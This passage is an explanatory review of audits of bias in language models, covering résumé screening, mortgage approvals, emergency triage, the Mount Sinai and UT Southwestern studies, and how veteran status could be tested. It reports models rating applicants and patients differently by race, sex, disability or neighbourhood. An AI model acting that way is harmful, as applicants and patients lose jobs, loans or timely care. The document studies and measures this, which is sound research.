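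None of these studies tested whether people decide differently after reading the different versions. Rickman argues that they probably would, citing research that how information is presented affects professionals' decisions, and doubts that meeting the person would fully correct a misleading summary. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving care managers either Gemma's male or female summary of the same record and comparing how many hours of care they approve. Both summaries would need the same name and pronouns, so that the managers' own views about men and women did not affect the result.

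There is better evidence that wording changes models' decisions. In experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues, rewriting a patient's message in a more dramatic tone changed the treatment advice, even though this was meant to preserve the medical facts. If a council used one model to summarise records and another to recommend care, differences in the first model's wording could lead the council to offer different care, and staff who saw only the final recommendation would have no reason to suspect it.

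## Do models rate job and loan applicants differently by group?

Often they do, but which group they favour varies. Most hiring audits find that an applicant's name changes scores or shortlisting rates only slightly, with white men favoured in some audits and Black women in others. Mortgage tests have found larger gaps, mostly against Black and Hispanic applicants, when the application states the applicant's race or the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood.

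### From a score to a shortlist

Researchers test models on three screening tasks: scoring applications one at a time, ranking them side by side, and retrieval. In retrieval, the model measures how similar each résumé is to the job advert, and the recruiter sees only the closest matches.

All three tasks end in a cut-off, so a small preference matters most to applicants near it. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. An employer who advances 50% of group A will advance 54% of group B. One who advances 10% of group A will advance 11.9% of group B, and one who advances 1% of group A will advance 1.3% of group B. Group B's relative advantage grows from 8% to 30% as the employer advances fewer applicants, even though the gap between the two averages stays the same.

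Many models give round scores, so a small average difference can reflect larger changes for a few applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored résumés from 0 to 100, mostly in multiples of five. An average gain of 0.38 points then means roughly that one résumé in 13 gains five points and the rest stay the same. With an 80-point cut-off, that gain helps an applicant who moves from 75 to 80 but not one who moves from 60 to 65. If a model must rank applicants without ties, even a preference too weak to change a score can decide who gets the last interview.

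The cut-off score can also change which group gets interviews at a higher rate. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. If the district had interviewed only applicants who scored 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have got interviews at a higher rate than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have had the higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates would have been nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise, and the groups may have differed in qualifications.

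Pooling results across many jobs can hide differences between groups. Fortune (2026) describes a Stanford-led study of Pymetrics, a hiring algorithm that had passed the company's own pooled test. When the researchers checked 1,746 positions separately, Black applicants' selection rate fell below a federal warning threshold in 10.62% of them.

### Retrieving résumés by similarity

A retrieval system uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The system converts the advert into a list a and each résumé into a list b, then calculates their cosine similarity:

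similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists leaves only their direction to affect the score, and a score of 1 means they point the same way. Adding a name to a résumé changes its numbers slightly, which can move its score above or below the cut-off.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe a test, first published in 2024, of three embedding models. They used 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés. They then ran 27 tests, one for each model and occupation, of whether the groups appeared equally often among the selected résumés.

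The selection favoured men's names in 51.9% of tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. It favoured white names in 85.1% and Black names in 8.6%. Black men's names did worse than white men's in every test.

These percentages count tests, not applicants. A test counts towards the 85.1% if it favoured white applicants by a statistically significant margin, however small. Coverage such as the University of Washington's summary, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), can easily leave the impression that white applicants took 85% of the places. The race figures are also puzzling because they cannot all be shares of 27 tests (8.6% of 27 is 2.3).

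Part of the racial gap could come from how rare the names are. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, and an embedding model might treat rare names differently whatever race they suggest. Rarity does not explain why the models favored Black women's names over Black men's in two thirds of the tests, since those two sets of names were about equally common.

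### Scoring studies that disagree

Gaebler and colleagues also ran a correspondence audit. They changed names, pronouns and other signs of identity to make eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, read the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's video interview. The models generally scored women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The differences were all under 0.3 standard deviations, and the racial differences were smallest in Mistral's models.

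The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt or supplied only the résumé. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not just matching teachers to pupils by race.

An and colleagues found a different pattern for Black men. They randomly combined work histories, education, skills and names into about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. The table compares how GPT-3.5 treated each group with how it treated similar white men. About 35% of all résumés reached the 80-point cut-off.

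| Group | Average score | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average, because Black women scored higher than white women while Black men scored lower than white men. An audit of race alone would therefore have found almost no difference. Gaebler and colleagues reported race and gender separately, so their averages could hide a similar penalty.

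The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they write that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower than white men.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model made yes-or-no interview decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants with Black and white names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and men 1.92 points more often than women. No later model significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants before correction for multiple tests, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the later models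 favoured women.

For comparison, the same paper cites a field experiment in which large US employers contacted white applicants 1.6 percentage points more often than Black applicants. GPT-3.5 had a larger gap than these employers. Among the later models, only Llama 3.1 8B clearly did, and its gap favored Black applicants.

Recruiters who check a model's recommendations may not correct its bias. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. They showed little racial bias when choosing on their own, but reproduced the system's bias when they saw its recommendations.

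### Disability-related awards

Few hiring audits cover disability, although Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which human employers discriminated against disabled applicants at least as much as against ethnic minorities. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of one CV for a research job at a software company. The second version added four achievements linked to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation.

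GPT-4 tended to rank a CV lower than an otherwise identical one when it had extra content that mentioned disability. An unbiased recruiter should rank the longer CV at least as high, because it contains everything in the other and more. The researchers made six of these longer CVs, which mentioned disability in general, depression, autism, blindness, deafness or cerebral palsy, and ran each comparison ten times. The size of the penalty depended on the disability. GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so a dislike of longer CVs is an unlikely explanation.

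The test used only one graduate student's CV and one job advert, so it is weak evidence about other applicants or jobs. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to approve each loan and suggested an interest rate. The researchers chose mortgages because they are strictly regulated, so a model ought to be careful with them. They do not expect banks to let a general chatbot underwrite loans.

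GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals as much as lowering their credit score by about 120 points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). The approval gap was 13.3 percentage points for applicants with low credit scores.

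All eight models in a wider test, run in April 2024, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more. The racial gap in approvals was equivalent on average to a 52-point difference in credit score, but two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, leaving little room for a gap. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly all prompts about white applicants. A lender that sent only the applicants without usable answers to a slower manual process would create another disparity.

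The gap in GPT-4 Turbo's approvals shrank to 1.3 points when only a name suggested race. When the researchers varied the applicant's city instead, approvals did not differ significantly between cities with many and few Black residents, but interest rates were 0.06 points higher in those with many. As a rough benchmark, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* puts the racial gap in human lenders' denials at 1 to 2 points after accounting for observable risk, and attributes at least part of that gap to risks the data did not record. The effect of names on GPT-4 Turbo is about as large, and the effect of a stated race is several times larger.

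Bowen and colleagues argue that the higher rates do not reflect higher risk, because Black and white borrowers in a second sample of 1,000 loans fell behind on payments about equally often. This is weak evidence of equal risk, because the figures in their January 2026 slides give a confidence interval for the difference of about −7 to +9 percentage points, which is wide given that only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

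Two experiments from 2026 tested newer open models and reached opposite results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with Black or white names and found no racial gap in approvals. It repeated its main analyses on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the applicant's neighbourhood to signal race. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, set in a mostly white area of the same city region with a similar average income. They kept the applicant's finances the same. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in the area, so the models did not have to infer it.

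| Model | Average extra denials in minority areas |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 percentage points |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 |

The widest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications when the area was Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was white.

Mistral's decisions were almost equal across groups, but its reasons for denial differed. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. "Other" gives applicants nothing specific to fix, such as a debt to pay off or a deposit to increase. Llama Open Finance, a Llama model trained further on financial text, cited credit history more often for minority areas, even though the prompts contained no credit history.

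That missing information may have inflated the gaps. A real underwriter would see a credit score, and a model without one has more reason to rely on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had also turned down all the applications, so the results may not apply to stronger applicants. Finally, every model was given the same prompt format instead of the one it was trained on, which could have changed the size of the gaps.

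### Why does the direction vary?

The clearest evidence comes from following one model through several studies.

| Model | Decision | Cue | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100 | Name | Women higher, Black men lower | An and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Score out of 5 | Name, pronouns | Women and minorities higher | Gaebler and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Interview, yes or no | Name | Men and white applicants favoured | *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* |
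| Llama 3.1 8B | Interview, yes or no | Name | Black applicants favoured | *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mortgage, yes or no | Neighbourhood | Minority areas denied more | Agarwal and colleagues |

A model therefore has no single direction of bias that an employer or bank could look up. The table does not show which difference between the tests changed the result, because the studies also used different applications and prompts, and perhaps different releases of GPT-3.5.

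Some comparisons better isolate the effect of the model or the cue used to indicate group. Bowen and colleagues kept the loans and the model the same but indicated race with a name instead of stating it, which made the gap much smaller but did not reverse it. In hiring, the result reversed when Törnberg switched from names to dialect, although his texts also changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* kept the prompt and applicants the same and changed only the model, and the direction of the gap reversed.

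The type of decision probably also matters, but the evidence is less direct. Most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* were more likely to select women for interviews, while all five models tested by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men. A single model could do both, and an employer who audited only its shortlists would miss the pay gap. However, the gendered descriptions in the résumés caused part of the gap that Keita and colleagues measured.

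The most popular explanation is that models learn human prejudice from their training text, and that later training meant to remove it overcorrects in some of them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* presents the shift after 2023 as consistent with this, and Gaebler and colleagues offer the same hypothesis in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for five 2026 models would fit a further move towards neutrality.

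The overcorrection theory remains conjecture. Its supposed starting point is one model, GPT-3.5, which two other studies found to favour women. Release date also cannot fully explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B came out four months apart, yet the first favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points and the second by a non-significant 0.16. A model that appears neutral in an audit may still favour some groups in use. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. None of these hiring audits tested the overcorrection theory directly by running the same résumés through one model before and after its later training.

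## When is a different answer justified?

A paired test counts any change in the answer as a disparity, but some changes are correct. A 30-year-old woman with sudden abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, so a model that suggested the same tests for her as for a man would be making a mistake. The right answer is less clear when a patient's sex or history makes one explanation more likely but dangerous ones remain possible. A clinical reason for a different answer also doesn't settle whether the law allows it.

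### Two views of fair treatment

On one view, identity should not affect the output at all. Most of the audits described so far are based on this view. It suits decisions about loans and jobs fairly well, and compliance is easy to test automatically.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a fair model must also recognise relevant differences between groups, an ability they call difference awareness. For example, the US military draft has applied to men but not women, and a model that says otherwise is wrong. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. One of the 32 was the benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, under which a model should be equally willing to approve a date with someone of any age or gender.

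Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them alike. Four sets contain factual questions, such as whether a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews when it hires an executive director (it may). The other four contain questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

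Each model gets two scores per set:

- Difference awareness is the share of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those right answers, divided by that same number plus the "alike" questions on which the model wrongly picked a group.

A model that gets 600 "different" questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 "alike" questions scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

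The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new one. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, one model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it said that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups they should have treated alike.

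Models may do better if they first decide whether a situation calls for different treatment and only then answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, reran the four value-based question sets on ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores generally rose with this two-step method, which gave the best difference awareness of the five methods compared in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. Defining the two principles in the prompt alone helped less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut.

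A low score on the value-based questions can also reflect disagreement with the answer key. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, and "yes" is scored as correct. A model that opposed affirmative action would get this wrong even if it could report the employment figures accurately. The scores also vary with the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports difference awareness scores from 0.02 to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B on the affirmative action questions.

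The two views are compatible if someone decides, case by case, whether identity matters. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* did this for about 2,500 pairs of prompts, using rules developed with domain experts, and then trained a model to respond consistently only where identity was irrelevant. This sorting can be difficult in medicine, where age, sex or a history of military service may matter for a diagnosis but not for how soon the patient needs to be seen. Wang and colleagues left medical reasons for different treatment out of their benchmark.

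### One set of symptoms

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models a message from a patient with a constant two-week headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. Only the stated age and sex changed between versions. Each model answered each version 30 times, for 630 replies in total. The table shows how often the models sent the patient to an emergency room.

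| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All three gaps at age 25 were statistically significant after correction. Most of the young women who were not sent to an emergency room got a doctor's appointment instead, although the models rated their symptoms about as severe as the men's.

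Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure around the brain with no identifiable cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in every reply about women aged 25 or 38, but in only 8 of 30 replies about men aged 38. Doctors usually manage IIH through outpatient clinics, so a model that diagnoses it may not recommend an emergency visit. The models more often raised the possibility of a tumour or other mass for men.

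This explanation fits the replies only partly. Claude also named IIH for every 25-year-old man, though it usually listed a mass too. Gemini mentioned a mass in 26 of 30 replies about 25-year-old women but sent none of the women to an emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini sent 20 of 30 young men there but mentioned a mass in only 10 of its diagnoses. Wong could test the explanation directly by putting the same diagnosis in every prompt and changing only the patient's sex.

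The study also used only one set of symptoms, so it shows almost nothing about how the models treat women with chest pain or a broken wrist. Wong did not ask clinicians what they would recommend. Many of the replies that recommended an appointment called for "urgent evaluation", so the practical difference may be smaller than it appears from the percentages.

### Can a correct statistic justify lower urgency?

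The models were right that IIH is more likely in a young woman. *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema* (Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 225 emergency patients in Berlin with suspected papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure in the skull. Doctors confirmed it in 85 women and 39 men. The published percentages imply that about 21 of the women (25%) and about 23 of the men (59%) had a cause other than IIH, such as a tumour, a blood clot or a build-up of fluid.

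However, urgency depends on how likely a dangerous condition is and how much harm waiting could do, and a 25% chance of a tumour or clot is high. If a hospital scans everyone whose risk is above 5%, both the woman and the man need a scan. Sex would change the decision only if the cut-off were between 25% and 59%.

*Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018) sets out specialist consensus guidelines under which every patient with papilloedema, regardless of sex, needs a brain scan and imaging of the brain's veins within 24 hours. Doctors can diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) only after ruling out other causes. The guidelines use the patient's sex later, when deciding how far to search for hidden causes. A "typical" patient is a woman of childbearing age with a body mass index above 30, and anyone else with apparent IIH gets a more extensive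 search. IIH can itself cause permanent loss of sight, so a long wait would be unsafe even if the diagnosis were correct.

The models also applied the statistic poorly. Wong's message did not mention the patient's weight, which matters a lot for IIH. The average IIH patient in Berlin was 35, so a woman of 38 fits the pattern at least as well as a woman of 25. Yet Claude sent every 38-year-old woman to an emergency room and almost no 25-year-olds.

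There is a reasonable case for lower urgency, but it is a weak defence of a 90-point gap between Wong's imaginary patient and a young man. Her risk is probably lower than 25%, because nobody had examined her eyes, whereas ophthalmologists had already referred all the Berlin patients. Only one of the 225 needed urgent surgery, and Knoche and colleagues suggest that a scan within 24 to 48 hours may be safe for stable patients. A prompt appointment with an eye examination might therefore be good care for her, and for the young man too.

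The same reasoning applies to the mental health referrals in the Mount Sinai study. Suppose 20% of gay patients and 10% of straight patients with a back injury have depression. Referring every gay patient and no straight ones would send four in five gay patients to an assessment they didn't need. It would also miss most of the patients with depression, because far more patients are straight. A nurse could instead ask everyone two screening questions, and the answers would be a much better guide to who has depression than sexual orientation is.

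### Checking the model against what happened

Wong could not establish which recommendation was right because the patient was invented. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas instead used real patients whose later condition was on record.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of three open models using emergency department records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. The researchers paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked each model which of the two to prioritise. With neutral clinical information, all three did much better than chance at picking the patient who later got worse. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's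 summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews also list homelessness, age and substance use among the details that moved high-risk patients down the queue.

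Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The frequent-visitor effect is therefore unlikely to be just noise, because random switching should have followed any added detail. The result does not rule out a racial effect in one of the models or hospitals.

Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the paired phrases did not always state the same facts. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The two patients have different medical risks, so some of the gap may come from the facts rather than the tone. If anything, a patient who injected heroin today has more reason to be seen quickly.

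If a model gives a woman level 3 and an otherwise identical man level 2, a paired test can't show which level is right. The UT Southwestern test uses patients' outcomes, so if a detail makes the model switch away from the patient who later got worse, that switch is a mistake. A hospital can count how many such mistakes the detail causes.

The test still does not show whether a detail is legitimate evidence. The researchers added each detail to a patient who was going to deteriorate, so any detail that lowers the patient's priority looks harmful, even if it is a good predictor. Age is on the list of harmful details, yet few doctors would want a triage model to ignore it. Suppose frequent visitors deteriorated half as often as other patients with the same symptoms. A model that gave them lower priority would usually be right about real frequent visitors but still do badly on this test. To find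 out whether the lower priority is justified, researchers would have to follow real frequent visitors and compare their outcomes with the model's ratings.

*EQUITRIAGE* made this kind of comparison for sex. Among patients whom DeepSeek rated equally urgent, women's and men's admission rates barely differed (a calibration gap of 0.013), even though the model tended to rate a woman as less urgent than an otherwise identical man. Women with such notes may need admission slightly less often, in which case the model's use of sex is partly justified. Or doctors may admit too few women, and the model matches their mistake. Admission records alone don't show which explanation is right.

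### When the records are biased

Staff decide whom to admit and whom to test, so their decisions affect what the records show. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white emergency patients at Beth Israel and at a Michigan hospital, matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage level. At Beth Israel, doctors admitted 37.7% of the white patients and 35.0% of the Black patients. They ordered blood cultures, which detect infections in the blood, for 10.3% of the white patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. But Black patients more often got a test for heart damage. The patients may have differed in ways the matching didn't cover, so these gaps don't prove unequal care.

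Differences in testing rates between groups can distort an audit, because researchers often count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients have a blood infection, and doctors test 80 of the Black patients and 90 of the white ones. A model that correctly rates all 200 as urgent will seem to have raised 20 false alarms among Black patients and 10 among white patients. A worse model that rated the untested patients as low-risk would look more accurate. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a widely used algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it treated healthcare costs as a measure of illness.

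The UT Southwestern result on race is less vulnerable to this problem, because the researchers added race to otherwise unchanged records. Biased records could still have affected which patients entered the test. For example, a Black patient with an undetected infection might have counted as the one who stayed well. Death is a more reliable outcome to use than admission or transfer to intensive care, because it depends less on what staff decide to record or do.

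Using a patient's race can sometimes correct for poor records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model that predicted bowel cancer partly from family history, which was recorded less reliably for some racial groups than for others. Adding race made the predictions more accurate and put more Black participants in the high-risk group.

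An older adjustment for race did the opposite. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a standard formula raised Black patients' kidney function scores by about 16%, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. The adjustment was based on a conjecture that Black Americans had more muscle, whereas Zink and colleagues checked that including race improved the predictions.

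## How do tests and the law treat veteran status?

Military service can be useful medical evidence but irrelevant to other decisions. A doctor might reasonably ask a veteran about blast injuries, but having served shouldn't lower a job applicant's score.

Researchers have barely tested how language models use a person's veteran status. No published audit appears to change only that detail in a triage, suicide-risk or hiring prompt and compare the answers. US law protects veterans fairly well as workers, but much less consistently as patients or borrowers.

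### Missing from the audits

Tamkin and colleagues list veteran status, income, health and religion among the characteristics they left out, and say their method could easily cover them. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) introduced HolisticBias, a set of sentence templates that combine a descriptor, such as a disability or a religion, with a noun. "Veteran", like "sibling" and "grandparent", is one of nine nouns that don't specify gender, so it mostly adds variety to sentences that test something else. The set also has descriptors such as "in the Army", but Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) point out in *WarBias* that these are only labels in neutral sentences.

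Recent hiring studies also leave out veteran status. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe an audit method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that varies sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, note that employers often ask applicants about veteran status, but their experiments vary only disability, gender and race.

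Some employers already record whether applicants identify themselves as protected veterans, as did the one large firm whose application records are used in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024). These employers could compare how often their models shortlist veterans and other applicants. That comparison wouldn't separate the effect of service from those of age, sex and experience, so it couldn't replace a paired test.

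### Stereotypes in Ukrainian and English

The closest thing to a test of veteran status is a benchmark that Makovska and colleagues at Ukrainian Catholic University released in November 2026. It covers veterans and internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. The researchers collected 74 stereotypes about veterans from surveys, monitoring reports and academic studies. Some concern psychological instability or competence at work. Others sound positive, such as the claim that all veterans are natural leaders of civilian teams.

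A Ukrainian language model turned these claims into 598 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence states the stereotype, one counters it and one is unrelated. At least two people reviewed nearly every Ukrainian set. GPT-6 Astra then translated the sets into English, and human proofreaders have not yet finished checking the translations.

The test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the sentences. Longer sentences are usually less probable, and the counter-stereotypes are longer in 84% of sets, so the researchers measured each sentence against a neutral version of itself:

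δ(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x is a sentence about veterans, and xₙ is the same sentence with "people" in place of "veterans". If the word "veterans" lowers the log-probability of the stereotype by 3 and that of the counter-stereotype by 4, the set counts as a preference for the stereotype, because the stereotype's log-probability fell by less. A model's score is the percentage of sets that show a preference for the stereotype, and 50% means no overall preference.

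The table shows the Ukrainian scores. A dash means that the 95% confidence interval included 50%.

| Model | Veterans | Displaced people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.3% | 73.9% |
| MamayLM 12B | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| Lapa 12B | 58.7% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9% | 36.1% |
| MamayLM 27B | – | – |

In Ukrainian, three of the six models preferred stereotypes about veterans. Two of those three also preferred stereotypes about displaced people, and did so more strongly. In English, no model preferred stereotypes about veterans overall, and MamayLM 12B preferred the counter-stereotypes (38.9%). An English-only test would have missed the Ukrainian result, although translation may account for part of the difference.

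An overall score can hide a preference on the most harmful claims. Annotators rated how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each stereotype. On the veteran claims in the "high" band, all four models built on Gemma 3 preferred the Ukrainian stereotype, with scores from 61.3% to 77.5%. One of them, MamayLM 27B, showed no preference overall. This evidence is moderate at best, because the four models share a base model and each claim got only two severity ratings, which sometimes differed widely.

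These scores measure associations, not decisions, and the benchmark's multiple-choice questions suggest that the two can differ. Each question describes a veteran and a person who never served, and asks which of them did something linked to a stereotype. In one version, the text doesn't say who did it, and the model must pick one of the two. All six models gave the stereotypical answer less than half the time in both languages (19.5% to 48.5%). The questions cover only 20 of the 74 claims, but they provide no evidence that a model that assigns a stereotype a higher probability will also act on it.

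In the same study, Makovska and colleagues also trained the models to make the stereotypical sentences less probable. This lowered the sentence scores in 46 of 48 trained versions, significantly in 35 of them, by between 5 and 51 points. But the share of stereotypical answers to the forced-choice questions about veterans rose or fell by less than 6 points.

Research on people shows a similar split. Makovska and colleagues cite a US study in which the public associated combat veterans with mental illness, substance abuse and violence, but did not discriminate against them. They cite another in which seeing veterans as heroes led people to steer them towards a narrow set of lower-paying jobs. An audit that tested only whether a model would interview a veteran could miss this steering, so it should also test which jobs the model would suggest.

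### How to audit veteran status

Adding "veteran" to a prompt changes more than one thing about the patient. It suggests possible exposure to smoke, explosions or trauma, and a different risk of suicide. The patient may also be eligible for other services. Most veterans are men, and many are older or have a disability, so the word also changes what a reader would guess about the patient's sex, age or disability if the prompt leaves them out.

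An auditor can control for sex, age and disability by stating all three in every version of a case. She should also vary them, because a model might treat a young female veteran differently from an older male veteran. The medical information needs a more careful design, like the one in the table for a patient with back pain and poor sleep who worked for eight years as either an army clerk or a county clerk.

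| | Exposure not mentioned | Exposure ruled out | Exposure stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Army clerk** | "Eight years as an army clerk" | "... no hazardous exposure or trauma" | "... injured in an explosion at work" |
| **County clerk** | "Eight years as a county clerk" | "... no hazardous exposure or trauma" | "... injured in an explosion at work" |

Every version includes a work history because the mere mention of a personal detail can change a model's output, as mentioning sexual orientation did in the Mount Sinai study.

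Suppose the model recommends a mental health assessment for 30% of the army clerks and 12% of the county clerks when the note doesn't mention exposure. If the gap disappears in the other two columns, the model was probably using military service to infer missing medical facts. A clinician might defend that, though asking the patient would be better. If the 18-point gap remains when the note rules out exposure and trauma, the label itself is affecting the recommendation.

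A model that refers a veteran in crisis to the Veterans Crisis Line is giving useful help that doesn't apply to most other patients, so the auditor should score where the model sends the patient separately from how urgent it rates the patient's need for care. Some prompts should also describe veterans who don't qualify for veterans' health care, because a model that treats all veterans as eligible could send a patient to a clinic that turns them away.

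For suicide risk, each version should state whether the patient has a gun, because a model might otherwise rate a veteran's risk higher by inferring access to one. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) cites higher rates of firearm suicide among veterans than among non-veterans, with a particularly large difference among women. A gap that remains when gun access is stated could still reflect a real difference in risk, which researchers could check only against real patients' outcomes.

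In a hiring test, the veteran's and the civilian's résumés should describe the same work, such as eight years of repairing trucks for the army or for a bus company, with the same dates and certificates. Military job titles and abbreviations can act as a proxy for service. For example, a retrieval system might give a veteran a low similarity score only because the advert uses civilian terms. An auditor can check for this by also testing a version of the military résumé written in civilian language.

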